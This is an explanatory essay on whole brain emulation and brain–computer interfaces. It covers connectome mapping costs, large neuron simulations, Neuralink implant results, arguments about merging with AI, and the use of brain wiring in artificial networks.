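Optimists such as Ray Kurzweil and Henry Markram reply that Turing's investigator could see only the inputs and outputs, whereas modern imaging and electrodes show some of what happens in between, as if the investigator could measure voltages inside the machine while it ran. Supercomputers can also test thousands of candidate equations a second. Thwaites and colleagues answer that somebody still has to think of the equations, which is extremely hard for abilities such as face recognition and language comprehension. They add that there are so many possibilities that better scanners and faster computers will hardly narrow them down.

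This last argument would also rule out training a language model, whose weights can take far more combinations of values than there are atoms in the universe. Training finds good values without trying every combination, because each step calculates which small changes reduce the error. Trained networks now recognise faces and answer questions about difficult texts. Their equations are probably not the brain's, which matters to a neuroscientist but not to someone who only wants the performance.

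Emulation also doesn't require anyone to solve Turing's puzzle of working out a program from its replies. Someone who copied the Manchester computer's memory could run the program without knowing what it calculated. A brain scan is only a partial copy, so researchers still have to infer what it misses from how the brain behaves. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recording neurons alone often doesn't provide enough information to determine a model's settings, so experimenters also have to switch neurons on and off and measure what changes.

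### What a mouse or a human would cost

The largest map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

Checking has been the most expensive step. Software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and correcting a single mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more. At that rate, correcting all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million working years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for the checking.

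Maximilian Schons writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that this once made brain emulation seem absurd to him, but he now sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Scientists can now expand brain tissue to twenty times its size so that light microscopes can image it, and they can label each neuron with its own colour. Google has released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that cuts human checking about 80-fold.

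| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest detailed map | Whole brain and nerve cord | 0.2% of the brain | Under a millionth of the brain |
| Estimated cost of a full map, if software does the checking | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | $100 million to a few hundred million | About $100 billion |
| Processors to run the simplest model | 1 | About 20 | About 20,000 |

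The cost estimate for a human brain is an extrapolation from the mouse and assumes that the cost per neuron keeps falling. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its normal connections. The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers have simulated a mouse cortex in more biological detail, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*.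 They built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't copy any one mouse's brain.

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly's brain, or one of similar size, could exist within three to eight years, and a human one within a few decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines whether emulations could arrive early enough to help people through the development of superintelligence. That looks doubtful on Schons's schedule if AI keeps improving as fast as it did in 2026. But better AI would also speed up brain mapping, as PATHFINDER already does.

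### Getting past human level

A more accurate emulation would be no more intelligent than the original brain, but a faster one could achieve more. At 100 times normal speed, an emulated scientist could do a century of thinking in a year. The Fudan simulation would have to run 12,000 times faster to reach that speed, even with its simplified neurons.

Researchers could also run many copies of an emulation, but each needs its own hardware. If emulating one human brain takes 20,000 GPUs, a data centre with a million GPUs could run 50 copies. Fifty copies of an outstanding scientist would be a valuable team, even if they all had the same blind spots.

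Modifying an emulated mind could make the mind itself more intelligent, but designing such changes requires an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence, which emulation does not. Without that understanding, experimenters could still proceed by trial and error, for instance by adding neurons to one region, testing the result and restoring a saved copy if the mind got worse. Such experiments would raise ethical concerns because the emulated mind might be a person.

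### What implants read and write

Implants connect a living brain to a computer instead of copying the brain. The N1, from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, has 1,024 electrodes on thin threads that a surgical robot inserts into the cortex. According to Asimov Press, electrode arrays usually record at most about 1,000 neurons, or one in every 86 million in the human brain.

By late January 2026, 21 people had received Neuralink's implant. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* compiles the company's own performance figures. Users with paralysis move a cursor by trying to move a hand, and several have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Ten bits a second is like picking the right square out of 1,024 every second. Some users typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

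A newer trial aims to restore speech. The implant records signals from the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords, and software converts them into speech sounds and then words. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes a man with the nerve disease ALS who uses the implant to speak in a synthetic version of his own voice. In November, CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reported that a participant had phoned his wife through the implant and given instructions to Grok, an AI agent. Neuralink has not published detailed figures for the speed or accuracy of these functions.

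All these functions rely on reading signals from the brain. Implants that send signals into the nervous system are older, and they also use few channels. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through about 20 electrodes, which is enough for many deaf people to follow speech.

### Merging with AI

Musk has long argued that people will need such links to merge with AI and so keep up with it. So far, the implant lets the participant give Grok commands. This is an enormous help to someone who can't move or speak, but the AI does the same work it would do for anyone who typed the same request.

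In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that a faster connection to a computer would make healthy people much more intelligent. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large amount of brain tissue interprets them. Extra information would not help a person think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improved too. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so a useful implant would have to be a replacement brain, which would amount to AGI. An AGI could run on a computer outside the body, so the surgery would be unnecessary.

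The brain can learn to use new signals from an implant, as it does with a cochlear implant. Supporters of implants might cite this, but Bostrom answers that the brain could learn just as well from a pattern on a screen. His case is weaker for information going out of the brain, since a computer mouse conveys only about ten bits a second. An implant that let an architect transmit a building as she pictured it would save her days of drawing, but it would not give her better ideas for buildings.

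Chalmers expects that if people added more and more computing hardware to their brains, the biological core would hold them back, and anyone who wanted to match the machines would probably have to give it up entirely. If the brain still did a tenth of the work, the combination could be at most ten times as fast as the brain alone. He suggests replacing the brain part by part, or scanning it and improving the copy. Either way, the person would end up as an enhanced emulation, which requires knowledge of the brain that researchers still lack.

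### Brain data for artificial networks

Neuroscience could also help by improving ordinary deep learning, as it has before. The design of convolutional networks, for example, comes partly from studies of the visual cortex. A connectome might show what else evolution built into brains before birth, and perhaps help networks learn from fewer examples.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) tries a direct version of this, using the fly's connectome as the architecture of a network that controls a simulated fly's body. To show that the real wiring is useful, such a network has to beat one of the same size with shuffled connections. Minnick and colleagues made this comparison on the task of finding the source of a smell. The real wiring scored 95% and the shuffled wiring 18%, but the networks were untrained, and training might have closed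 much of the gap. Flies also evolved to do this task, so the result gives little reason to expect that their wiring would help with mathematics or language.

Other researchers want to train networks on brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect data over five years and train a model of the human brain on it, and reports doubts about whether this is useful or feasible. Recordings might capture parts of human thinking that people never write down. But the best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, and only in animals. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 860,000 times as much data per second, so for now text and video are far easier to collect.
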